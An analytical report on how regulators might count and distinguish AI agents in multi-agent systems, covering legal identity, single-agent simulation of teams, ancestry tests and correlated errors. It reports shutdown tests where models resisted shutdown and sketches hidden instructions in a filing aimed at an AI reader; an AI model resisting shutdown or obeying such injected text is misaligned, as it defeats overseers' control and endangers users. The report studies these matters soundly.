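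Even so, two developers can train models from scratch on much the same public text. These models have separate histories in the legal sense but may have learned the same errors. Common descent also matters less as training continues. A model that has had as much further training as its original received may retain little or much of the original's behavior. The European Commission's one-third rule for outside modifiers sets a threshold for further training, but for a different purpose.

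### Counting by goals

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) starts from a different legal problem, which is how the law should decide which AI caused a harm. In its example, a householder accepts an offer to improve a slow internet connection. An agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out some cheap open-source agents. The police arrive months later because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access point, and by then some of the agents no longer exist.

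Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identity, which connects each action by an AI to a human or company that can answer for it, from thick identity, which divides the AIs themselves into lasting units with stable, coherent goals. They think the law will need both, because owners can't foresee or supervise everything a capable agent does, much as a shop can't prevent every crime by its staff. Penalties would then have to work on the agent directly. For that, the agent must change its behaviour when a penalty would obstruct its goal, but it doesn't have to be conscious.

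Their argument for counting by goals uses identical twins, Anna and Betty. In one version, Betty cares nothing for Anna, and Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does. Punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two. In the other version, both are content as long as either gets what she wants. Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes or give Betty her money before a court can seize it, so the law has to treat the twins as one, or they will exploit being treated as separate people. Four agents that all work for the same result, whichever of them achieves it, are like the second pair of twins. If a regulator suspended agent C, agent B could take over its work.

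Identifying the goals is hard in practice, and Arbel and colleagues list six obstacles. Agents work in swarms. Models from different companies work together. An agent's parts can be replaced one at a time until none of the originals remain. Many agents exist only for minutes. A copy may include only the weights, or the instructions and memories as well. Observers have to infer goals from behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour.

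Arbel and colleagues also discuss shutdown tests that Palisade Research published in July 2025. Models that already resisted being shut down did so more often when warned that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. That is possible, but the warning also makes the shutdown sound more final, so the result is weak evidence about where one agent ends and another begins.

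One proposal avoids the search for goals by creating an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and a public registry would record its owners. The owner would give a secret digital key to an AI manager, which could issue limited permissions to other agents. In the financial-report system, A might hold the key, B might have permission to buy market data up to a set price, and D might have permission to run code but not to spend money. The law would attribute every action taken under the key to the A-corp, whichever models produced it.

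### Would the goals become coherent?

The registry and the key would establish thin identity without any theory of goals. For thick identity, Arbel and colleagues rely on incentives and selection. Agents need money and computing power to achieve anything, and if a manager gives broad permissions to an agent with other aims, that agent will use the A-corp's resources for those aims. Managers therefore have an incentive to share control only with agents whose goals match their own. When managers misjudge this, their badly organised A-corps waste their assets and fail, leaving the coherent ones.

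This argument rests on an analogy with companies and remains largely untested. Arbel and colleagues have put a simulation online in which language models respond to changing legal incentives. It supports the premise that penalties can change what models do, but it does not show that a group of agents with a shared account becomes more coherent over time.

The incentive mechanism requires a manager to know its own goals and judge those of others, and Arbel and colleagues accept that it may be unable to do either. Even an exact copy of the manager may be a rival if each one's goal is to be the agent that helps the user. The selection mechanism requires failure to be final. A developer that tops up the account of a badly run A-corp removes the pressure to run it well. So does an owner who withdraws the profits, since the manager then has less to gain from using the assets carefully. Selection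 also works only after failures occur, which is acceptable for wasted money but much less so for serious harm.

Arbel and colleagues also concede that lower-level agents need not share the managers' goals. They expect the A-corp to act coherently, much as a firm can follow one strategy with employees who don't care about it. That may be enough for liability, but it doesn't suffice to define "distributed", because coherence inside each A-corp doesn't show that A-corps differ from one another. The company behind the copied build could register its four agents as four A-corps, each with coherent goals, and those goals could be identical.

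Arbel and colleagues expect the costs of registration and capital to discourage needless A-corps, and point out that AT&T does not deal with its customers through millions of subsidiaries. But setting up four A-corps would cost far less than setting up millions, and a law that rewarded distribution would give companies a reason to pay. To prevent this, a regulator would have to compare goals across A-corps, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

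### Choosing by purpose

The table applies the six criteria to the four builds. "Yes" means that the agents count as separate.

| Criterion | Copied | Fine-tuned | Jointly trained | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | No | No, if one company runs it | Yes |
| Replaceable parts | Mostly | Mostly | No | Yes |
| Goals | Depends on instructions | Depends on instructions | No | Usually |
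| Memory | Depends on access | Depends on access | Depends on access | Usually |
| Weights | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training | No | No | No | Yes |

Most of these criteria are matters of degree. Control can be partial, goals can overlap, and models can be more or less related. Only the test for identical weights gives a clear yes or no, and it is among the easiest to evade.

Some criteria also rank the builds in opposite orders. The jointly trained build is more distributed than the copied build by weights, but less distributed by replaceability. A law could avoid the conflict by requiring all six criteria, but then little except the independent build would pass. A company that ran four unrelated models to check each other would not qualify. If any one criterion were enough, almost every product would qualify. Under a points system, lawmakers would still have to choose between the criteria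 when setting the points for each, but the choice would be less visible.

The choice of criteria has to follow from the rule's purpose. If the purpose is accountability, control should come first, because the rule must identify somebody who could have prevented the harm and can pay for it. The law doesn't need to decide whether the group is one agent. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) separates legal agency, the capacity to change rights and duties by acting, from moral agency, which depends on intentions. Philosophers still dispute whether a corporation itself acts. French held that its internal decision structure makes it an agent, while Velasquez replied that every action originates in its members. Courts enforce corporate contracts regardless, and a regulator could likewise hold one company liable for the whole copied build.

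If the definition is meant to ensure that agents fail independently, so that one fault does not bring down the whole system and one agent can catch another's mistakes, training history and weights matter more than ownership. Four unrelated models might qualify even if one company owns them all, but copies of the same downloaded model should not, even if four companies run them. Even separate training is only indirect evidence that agents will not fail together, which statistical tests can check directly.

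None of the six criteria measures whether a system's capability is limited. Restrictions on memory and tools may limit what each agent can do, but an orchestrator combines the agents' results. A rule meant to limit capability would therefore have to consider what the agents can do together, given their actual permissions. The independent build counts as separate on more criteria than any other, but it may still be the most capable of the four, because each company can supply the best model for its part of the job.

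## When many agents are copies of one model

In the copied build, four agents share one set of weights and differ only in their contexts. A context is the text a model receives before it writes anything: its instructions, a description of its tools and a record of the work so far. The program turns the model from a document reader into an analyst by sending it agent D's context instead of agent C's.

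### A team in commercial use

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the feature that lets the company's Claude models research a topic on the web. A lead agent, or orchestrator, plans the research and saves the plan outside its context, because the software cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens. It creates subagents, usually three to five at a time, and gives each one an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and limits to its task. The subagents search in parallel, each in its own context, and send back condensed findings. The lead agent then orders more searches or passes the findings to another agent, which adds citations.

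Anthropic's engineers shaped these roles mainly by rewriting prompts. When the lead agent gave its subagents instructions that were too short, one studied the 2021 car chip shortage while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. The subagents had the same abilities, so only better instructions could stop them from duplicating each other's work.

In the company's own test of research tasks, a team with Claude Opus 4 as its lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as its subagents (both models from May 2025) scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent. The subagents were copies of each other but not of the lead. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed, while the team divided up the work and succeeded.

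The two sides did not use the same amount of computation, though. Anthropic reports that a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. So it is unclear how much of the team's advantage came from having several agents and how much from using more tokens.

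### One conversation in place of four agents

Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, asked whether one agent could do the work of a whole team when every member runs on the same model. They define a workflow as a directed graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is an agent, listed with its base model, system prompt (its standing instructions) and tools, and each arrow shows where a message can go next and under what conditions. The agents in the copied build look like this:

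| Agent | Base model | Prompt | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | *b* | Divide the task, write the report | None |
| B | *b* | Find news and filings | Web search |
| C | *b* | Extract figures | Document reader |
| D | *b* | Analyse trends | Code interpreter |

A workflow is homogeneous if all its agents have the same base model, as they do here. The fine-tuned build isn't homogeneous because its four sets of weights differ.

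The central proposition concerns a single model that keeps one running conversation and takes each role in turn. Xu and colleagues prove that it produces the same distribution of transcripts as separate agents would, meaning that every possible record of the work is equally likely in both systems. They assume three conditions:

- A tool always has the same effect when it receives the same input.
- The rule that selects the next agent depends only on the visible history and the tools' results.
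- The model chooses its words deterministically, or both systems use the same random numbers.

The proof is by induction. It shows that the two systems match at the start and that, if they match at one step, they also match at the next. In the copied build, both systems start with the customer's request and send it to *b* with A's instructions, so A's first message has the same probabilities in each. If A asks for filings 70% of the time and for news 30% of the time when it runs separately, it does the same in the single conversation.

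Suppose the histories match up to some later step. The second condition ensures that both systems select the same next agent, say C. Both then run the same weights on the same instructions and history, so C's possible messages have the same probabilities in each system. The first condition ensures that C's document reader returns the same text. The histories therefore still match after this step, and the same argument applies to each further step until A finishes the report.

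The third condition is stronger than the result requires. If both systems draw their words at random from the same probabilities, their transcripts already have the same distribution. Sharing the random numbers makes the transcripts match word for word.

A more important assumption is that every agent sees the whole history. In the financial-report system, D might receive C's figures but never the filings. To reproduce that, the single agent's program would have to keep a separate record for each role and show the model only the current role's record. This is possible, but the "single conversation" would then be four contexts run by one program, as in the copied build.

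### What the single conversation saves

A model has to process a text before it can continue it. It can store the intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache and reuse them as the conversation grows. Without the cache, the model has to process the whole history again at every step.

Xu and colleagues compare the two costs. If L is the length of the history at a given step and ΔL is the number of tokens added since the previous step, then:

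reading cost for separate agents ∝ sum of L over all steps

reading cost for one conversation ∝ sum of ΔL over all steps

Writing takes the same amount of compute in both cases. Suppose the history starts at 1,000 tokens and grows by 500 before each of the next three steps. Separate agents read 1,000 + 1,500 + 2,000 + 2,500 = 7,000 tokens, while the single agent reads 1,000 + 500 + 500 + 500 = 2,500.

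Separate agents often share a cache, although this comparison assumes they don't. *Efficient Serving for Dynamic Agent Workflows with Prediction-based KV-Cache Management* (2026) explains that common programs for running models can reuse cached text across requests from different agents. In principle, an agent could find more than 90% of what it needs in the cache, although limited memory often prevents this. A company can therefore keep four separate agents and still get much of the saving. Different base models cannot share a cache like this, so if two supposedly different models reuse each other's cache, they are probably the same model.

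### The experiments

Xu and colleagues tested workflows from two automatic design programs, the existing AFlow and their own OneFlow. OneFlow uses one language model to propose changes to a workflow and a second to make the workflow cheaper. It tends to produce fewer agents with longer instructions. They ran each workflow first with separate agents and then as one conversation. The workflows ran mainly on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The table gives its scores out of 100 on two tests each of coding, mathematics and question answering.

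| Test | AFlow, separate agents | AFlow, one agent | OneFlow, separate agents | OneFlow, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding) | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| MBPP (coding) | 78.8 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 93.6 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 55.6 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| HotpotQA (questions) | 72.1 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP (questions) | 83.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 |

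The single agent did at least as well as the team on every test with OneFlow, but with AFlow it scored lower than the team on four of the six, with the largest gap on HotpotQA. Across all six tests, the single agent cost about 35% less with AFlow and 20% less with OneFlow. These cost figures are estimates that assume an ideal cache, because the model ran on OpenAI's computers. On a travel-planning test that required tools, the single agent also matched the teams at lower cost.

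The sequence of steps seems to matter more than whether one agent or several carry them out. On the DROP benchmark, GPT-4o mini scored 66.2 when it answered directly and 78.9 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. AFlow's team of agents raised this to 83.1, and one agent following the same workflow kept most of the gain.

Xu and colleagues also measured speed on Qwen-3 8B, an open-weight model from 2025. The single agent was slightly faster than the team with AFlow (53.5 seconds against 55.0) and slightly slower with OneFlow (4.8 against 4.3), so it saved little or no time despite the large saving in estimated cost. With AFlow, the single agent also scored higher on HumanEval, 90.5% against 86.8%, while reading about 42% more tokens because it saw more of the history. This improvement fits poorly with the proposition, which implies no difference. The experiments show that one conversation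 can roughly match a team, but they do not show that the two are equivalent in practice.

In a pilot study, Xu and colleagues mixed GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku, another small model from 2024. The mixed team scored 85.5 on DROP, above every GPT-4o mini system but below the 87.5 of a team that used only Haiku. They conclude that a single model can match the mixed team. That seems to overstate their results, because their best single GPT-4o mini agent beat the mixed team on both coding tests but trailed it on the other four. They tested only one automatically designed mixture and acknowledge that a well-designed one could do better.

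### Why simulation does not make the copies one actor

Running copies of a model separately need not make a product more capable if the copies share a history and follow the same steps. Although one conversation can replace the four agents, they are not necessarily a single actor.

The proof doesn't show that sharing a base model makes a group of agents one actor. It uses the common base model only to ensure that both systems consult the same weights at each step. A computer that held all four models from the independent build and loaded the right one for each turn would also meet that requirement. It would reproduce the independent build's transcripts, though with a smaller saving from the cache, and the four companies would still be separate. Whether a group is one actor depends on facts that a matching transcript leaves out, such as who can change the agents and what each agent is pursuing.

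The proposition also leaves out several features of real multi-agent products, including private information. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proves that communication cannot add information about the answer if every agent already has all the relevant evidence. Communication can add information if the evidence is divided. For example, suppose three agents each hold a random 0 or 1 and must say whether the number of ones is odd. Any one or two of them can only guess, but all three can work out the answer by sharing their numbers.

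Copies of one model can communicate poorly even when they have a reason to communicate. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, chose among four candidates. All five saw the evidence that favoured a wrong candidate, but each saw only part of the evidence for the right one. After debating, they chose correctly 18% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A single copy with all the evidence chose correctly 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth as many tokens.

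The company behind the copied build could give one agent all the evidence at any time. In the independent build, the four companies may be unwilling or legally unable to pool their data, in which case nobody can put all the evidence in a single conversation. Adding more copies would not create this obstacle, because it comes from who holds the data.

Separate permissions can make a product safer even if they add nothing to what it can do. Suppose a filing contains hidden instructions for any AI that reads it to run a harmful program. C reads the instructions but cannot run code, and D can run code but receives only C's figures. If the model played both roles in a single conversation, the hidden instructions would still be in the history when it took D's role. A regulator could reasonably give credit for this barrier without accepting that C and D are independent, as long as it checks that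 the company maintains the barrier.

Running agents in parallel mostly affects speed. Anthropic found that running subagents and their tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries. One agent could do the same searches in sequence but would finish later. The delay hardly matters for a quarterly report but could matter a great deal in an attack on a computer network. Timing can also change the result, because two searches ten minutes apart may return different news, which violates the proposition's first condition.

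### Long tasks and fresh contexts

Long tasks are harder to handle in a single conversation, because models tend to make more mistakes as their contexts grow. Xu and colleagues suggest summarising older parts of the conversation and say that their proposition still applies if the summaries preserve the choice of next agent. That claim seems too strong, because the model may still write something different when it sees a summary instead of the original.

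Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model the trade-off. A single agent carries a growing context, while a chain of fresh agents starts each step with a short summary but loses something at every handoff. They measure unreliability as the negative logarithm of the probability of success, so that losses from successive steps add up. In the simplest case, where unreliability rises in a straight line with context length, the chain wins when

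number of steps > 2(h + λs) / (λk)

Here h is the loss at each handoff, s is the length of the summary in tokens, k is the number of tokens that each step adds, and λ is the extra unreliability from each token of context. In their illustration, an agent reconciles a ledger one transaction at a time, with h = 0.02, s = 300, k = 400 and λ = 0.000005. The threshold is 21.5, so one agent should handle a ledger of up to 21 transactions, and a chain should handle a ledger of 22 or more.

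Anchan and Sen then measured these effects in a real model and predicted that a chain of agents handling five transactions each would start to win when the ledger reached about 10 transactions. The chain did win at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, but they did not test shorter ledgers, so the figure of 10 remains a prediction.

In this model, a single agent that clears its context and continues from its own summary counts as a chain. A company could describe the same program as one agent with good memory management or as twenty agents working in turn, and a rule based on the number of agents would give regulators no principled way to choose between the descriptions.

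### One agent against many on an equal budget

A single agent can be made to follow a team's steps, or it can be given the team's budget and left to work in its own way. Several studies from 2026 compare teams with the second kind of single agent, and their results conflict.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start from a theorem called the data processing inequality. If one agent has the full context C and the others see only messages M that it derives from C, then

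I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where Y is the correct answer and I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can lose information about the answer but cannot add any. An ideal reader of the full context therefore does at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages.

Tran and Kiela tested this with questions that require several facts, using Gemini 2.5 and two open-weight model families. With 1,000 tokens for thinking, a single agent averaged 41.8% and the best of five team designs averaged 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the scores were almost equal, at 42.6% and 42.3%. Real models do not use their context perfectly, however, and when 70% of the context was replaced with random tokens, a team whose agents worked in sequence did clearly better than a single agent.

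Most other comparisons have had similar results. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies and found that teams scored on average 4.2 percentage points lower than single-model baselines that had several attempts or matched resources. Teams had beaten a single attempt in 123 cases, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared once the single model could try several times. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so they are not a fair sample of the field. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports that a team given two to three times as much computation as one agent only tied with it.

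The best evidence for teams comes from long tasks where the agents can check their score as they work. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave identical agents a shared workspace with no manager or assigned roles. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 8.0% of games, against 2.2% for the best of five copies working alone. Matching the team would have taken 33 copies working alone.

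For two games that benefited from communication, Park and colleagues also gave a single agent as many moves as the whole team, though they did not equalise tokens. In one game, the team finished in 65% of trials, while the single agent never got above 10%. In the other, the team finished in 15% and the single agent in none. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily on the benchmark, so the experiment shows how much sharing helped one model, but does not show a lasting limit on single agents.

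Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, ran 100 copies of Qwen3.8-27B for 12 hours each. Ten teams of ten, each with a shared forum, beat 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks, and by 27% on average. On a machine-learning task, two agents working together for 6 hours beat one that worked for 12. Adding a teammate raised the single agent's average score by 5.4 points, compared with 0.7 points for doubling its time.

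These results are more compatible with the sceptical ones than they seem. In both sets of experiments, a scoring program gave the agents feedback on which ideas worked. The argument from the data processing inequality leaves out such new information from outside. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists outside checks among the conditions under which communication can help, along with divided evidence and models that make different mistakes. When Park and colleagues cut each agent's allowance to a fifth, so that the whole team had no more than a single agent would, the team did worse. On a set of computer tasks without a reliable measure of progress, two agents also did no better than two separate attempts.

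Whether dividing a task helps also depends on the base model. In *WybeCoder* (2026), a study of AI-written code with proofs of correctness, splitting the work into subgoals helped Gemini 3, but Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 did better with one agent working in sequence.

The teams' success is also consistent with the simulation result. One program with one set of weights could reproduce a five-agent team by keeping five contexts, advancing each in turn and copying messages between them. The single agent that lost to the team instead followed one line of work with a larger budget.

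Copies of one model can therefore do things together that one copy fails to do alone, even though they are not independent in any sense that matters to a regulator. Wang and colleagues warn that tests of single agents may understate what teams can do, so a regulator who tested the base model in one conversation could underrate the copied build. Counting its agents would not correct the error, because teams can also score lower than the same number of agents working alone. This happened on three tasks when Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager that assigned the work. The copied build also has a manager, agent A, so its capability has to be tested with the whole team running as customers would use it.

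## Testing for common ancestry and common errors

Anyone with the weights can recognise the copied build. The fine-tuned build is harder to recognise because its four sets of weights differ and the company could claim it made the four models separately. A regulator can test that claim by looking for traces of a common ancestor, or can ignore the models' history and measure how often they make the same mistakes. The two tests sometimes give opposite answers.

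### Comparing weights

Developers start training from random weights, and the finished weights keep traces of that starting point. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) uses these traces to test whether two models started from separate random weights. The null hypothesis, the assumption the test may reject, is that the two models' final weights are statistically independent. This holds whenever each model began from its own random draw, because the paper treats everything else about training, including the data, as fixed.

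Testing whether two models share an ancestor requires knowing how similar their weights would be if they were unrelated. Training many unrelated models to find out would cost far too much, so the test uses shuffled copies of a model instead. Shuffling the hidden units in a layer does not change the model's outputs. Ordinary training methods also treat all units alike, so shuffling the starting weights and then training gives the same result as training first and then shuffling. A shuffled copy is therefore exactly as likely a product of training as the original. Statisticians call such copies exchangeable, and making one takes very little computation.

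Suppose a regulator wants to test the models behind agents C and D:

1. Choose a measure of similarity between two sets of weights, such as how small the distance between them is.
2. Measure the similarity of C and D.
3. Shuffle C's hidden units at random T times, and measure how similar each shuffled copy is to D.
4. Calculate the p-value, which is the probability of so high a similarity if the models really were independent:

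p = (1 + number of copies at least as similar to D as C is) / (T + 1)

If the models are independent, the real C is no more likely to resemble D than its shuffled copies are, so its rank among them is random. If both models descend from one base model, C's 17th unit still does much the same job as D's 17th unit. Shuffling breaks this correspondence, so the real C resembles D more than any of its copies do. With T shuffled copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(T + 1), or 0.01 for 99 copies. Reaching one in a million this way would take about a million copies.

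Zhu and colleagues also have a faster method that needs no copies. It pairs each hidden unit in one model with a similar unit in the other. In related models, units mostly pair with the unit in the same position, while in unrelated models the order of the pairing is random. A standard formula converts the amount of order into a p-value for each layer, and another combines these p-values.

Zhu and colleagues tried these tests on 21 public models that share the design of Meta's Llama 7B and come from six separate base models. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 had a common ancestor, and the tests identified all of them. With 99 copies, related pairs had p-values of 0.01, the minimum possible. With the pairing method, their p-values were too small for the software to represent. When Llama 2 was compared with four unrelated models, the p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.98, as they should for independent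 models.

The test still identified Llama 2 as the ancestor of Llemma, one of the 21 models, even though Llemma had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, or 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2. If a single outside company had done all of that further training, the compute used would have been enough to pass the European Commission's one-third mark.

The method has confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2 70B. It can't show whether D descends from C or both descend from something else, but that distinction hardly matters for the fine-tuned build.

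### When someone has altered the weights

A company could defeat the basic test by shuffling a model's hidden units after fine-tuning. The units would no longer be in the same order as those of the model's relatives, so the real model would look no more similar to its relatives than the shuffled copies do.

Zhu and colleagues therefore built a separate test for models that someone may have changed on purpose. It relies on a common type of layer in which each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, and the network multiplies their results. Anyone who reorders the units apparently has to reorder both sets the same way, or the outputs will change. The test pairs C's units with D's using the first set, then again using the second, and checks whether the two pairings agree. If C's 5th unit pairs with D's 812th both times, and most other units also keep the same partner, the models are related.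 In unrelated models, the two pairings agree only by chance.

This test has no mathematical guarantee, because nobody can list every way of altering a network while preserving its outputs. But its values for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as genuine p-values would be, and its values for the related pairs were almost zero. To try the test against a fairly serious attempt at evasion, Zhu and colleagues replaced one of the 32 feedforward layers in Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, with a new layer twice as wide, which they trained from scratch to do the old layer's job. They repeated this for each layer in turn. The test detected the relationship every time, even when applied only to the replaced layer.

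The same method can find which parts of two models are related. Meta has said that it made its small Llama 3.2 models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, which means removing some of its weights. By comparing every layer of one model with every layer of the other, Zhu and colleagues worked out which of the larger model's 32 blocks had probably supplied the 28 blocks of Llama 3.2 3B. They also found that StripedHyena-Nous-7B shares its embedding layer (which turns tokens into numbers) and some other components with Mistral 7B, although the two models have different designs. If a law depended only on whether two models have a common ancestor, it would be unclear how to apply it to a model that inherited a few of its layers.

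### Testing ancestry from outputs

These tests need the weights of both models, which a regulator may not have. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only the outputs of one model and the order of the other model's training data. A palimpsest is a parchment on which later writing covers traces of earlier writing. Language models are somewhat similar, because they memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training.

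Suppose a regulator suspects that agent C runs on a descendant of base model M. The regulator samples passages from M's training data, notes when M saw each one, and obtains the probability that C's model gives to each. If C's model descends from M, it should tend to give higher probabilities to passages from late in M's training. If it isn't a descendant, the probabilities should correlate with M's training order only by chance, even if C's model trained on the same passages, because M's developer shuffled them at random. The test therefore gives an exact p-value.

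Some passages are easier to predict than others, which obscures the pattern. Kuditipudi and colleagues reduce this problem by subtracting the log-probabilities that an unrelated model gives to the same passages, which cuts the number of queries needed to about a tenth. The remaining correlation is typically only between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. They estimate that 64 million tokens are usually enough for a p-value below 0.001, which would have cost about $180 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini at May 2025 prices. One model that had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens after the pass being tested required 256 million.

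They tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two model families whose developers publish their training data in order. The p-value was at most 10^-8 in all but six cases. In three of the weakest cases, fine-tuning had made the model far worse than its base model at predicting ordinary text, so a company that escaped detection this way would have damaged its own product. The test also showed that one widely used Pythia model had almost certainly been trained on a different version of the data from the one in its documentation. The mistake seems to have been unintentional, which suggests that a regulator should be careful with paperwork about ancestry even when it has no reason to suspect a company.

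Sometimes a regulator will have text that an agent wrote but no way to query the agent. One option is to count how many phrases in the text also occur in each part of M's training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues say this takes several hundred thousand tokens, but that looks optimistic. In their main experiment, the median p-value was still 0.3 with 640,000 tokens and fell to 0.025 with 1.28 million.

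Another option is to retrain the last part of M several times with the data in a different order, and check whether the text is more probable under the real M than under the retrained versions. This test needs only a few hundred tokens. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the median p-value was about 0.001, although it varied a lot between trials. The retraining takes a lot of compute, and the method is easier to defeat. In experiments with very small models, it stopped working once the suspect model's fine-tuning used about 1% as much data as the original training.

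Comparing both models' answers to the same questions is not a reliable test of ancestry, although it would be much simpler. Kuditipudi and colleagues applied one such method to two Pythia models that began separately and trained on nearly the same data. The method gave them a similarity of 0.80, higher than the 0.77 between one of them and its fine-tuned version. Zhu and colleagues found that Code Llama's predictions differed more from those of its ancestor, Llama 2, than some unrelated models' predictions did.

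### Imitation from a fresh start

If unrelated models can behave alike, an ancestry test can miss similarities that a regulator cares about. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if each began from its own random weights, even if one was "distilled from the outputs of the other". They trained two OLMo models in the same way on the same data, varying only the starting weights and the order of the data. The tests found no relationship, which is correct under their definition, but the two models probably behaved alike in many ways.

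A company could evade the weight tests by distilling one base model into four "student" networks that start from fresh random weights, instead of fine-tuning it four times. Every pair would pass, even if all four students had learned the base model's error of reading thousands of dollars as plain dollars.

The weight tests can link an imitator to the original model if it inherited weights as well as behaviour. They identified DistilGPT-2, a small imitation of OpenAI's GPT-2, as related to GPT-2, presumably because its developers started with some of GPT-2's weights.

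The output test may do better because it has a broader null hypothesis, that a model is independent of M's whole training run. A student that learned from M's answers is not independent of that run, and some trace of the order of M's data could in principle pass to the student through those answers. But the derivatives that Kuditipudi and colleagues tested had all inherited weights, so their results don't show whether such a trace would be strong enough to detect.

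A positive result from an ancestry test is strong evidence that the models share an origin. A negative result shows little about how they will behave, so a regulator has to examine their mistakes to find that out.

### How often models make the same mistakes

The usual method is to give several models the same questions with known answers and compare their errors. Overall agreement would be misleading, because two good models agree mostly by both being right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

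Kim and colleagues' first dataset covered 71 models and 14,042 questions from Helm, a public leaderboard. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that both erred at random would pick the same wrong answer a third of the time. When both models in a pair erred, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. The second dataset covered 349 models and 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options. Agreement there was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% expected by chance. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well job applicants suited various jobs, and again found that the models' errors were correlated.

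They then tested which features of a pair of models predicted agreement. On Helm, coming from the same company added only 2.2 percentage points, while a rise of one standard deviation in the accuracy of either model added about 5.5. On the Hugging Face data, the same company added 6.6 points and the same base architecture 7.6, and accuracy mattered less. This may be partly because many of the open-weight models on that leaderboard are fine-tuned versions of each other. The results suggest that separate ownership helps somewhat, but that a regulator can't rely on it.

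Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, a model from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. Agreement that close would be a good reason to run an ancestry test, but it doesn't show whether either model was derived from the other.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that takes account of all the questions and of how confident each model is. They call it CAPA:

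CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair being tested. Suppose each question has four options, and both models give the right one a probability of 80% on average. Independent models would both be right 64% of the time and would choose the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time, so chance agreement is about 65.3%. If observed agreement is 75%, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than chance predicts, and 1 means they agree completely.

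Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group, so that fine-tuning and distillation within one company would not distort the results. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Harder questions explained little of the rise, and a different network design did not seem to prevent it. Goel and colleagues could not identify the cause, but the pattern suggests that buying the best model from each of four companies may not produce independent agents.

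Similarity also affects how well one model can check another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjustment for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). In the financial-report system, A could judge C's figures just as generously without any instruction to do so.

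Kim and colleagues' measure doesn't account for how often two models err on the same cases, which matters when one checks the other. Suppose A and C each misread 10 of 100 filings, but they have only one misread filing in common, on which they give the same wrong figure. They agree on 100% of their joint errors, yet A could still catch nine of C's ten mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by dividing the number of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. Here that is 1 in 19, or about 5%. If A and C made the same ten errors, it would be 100%.

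### The effective number of agents

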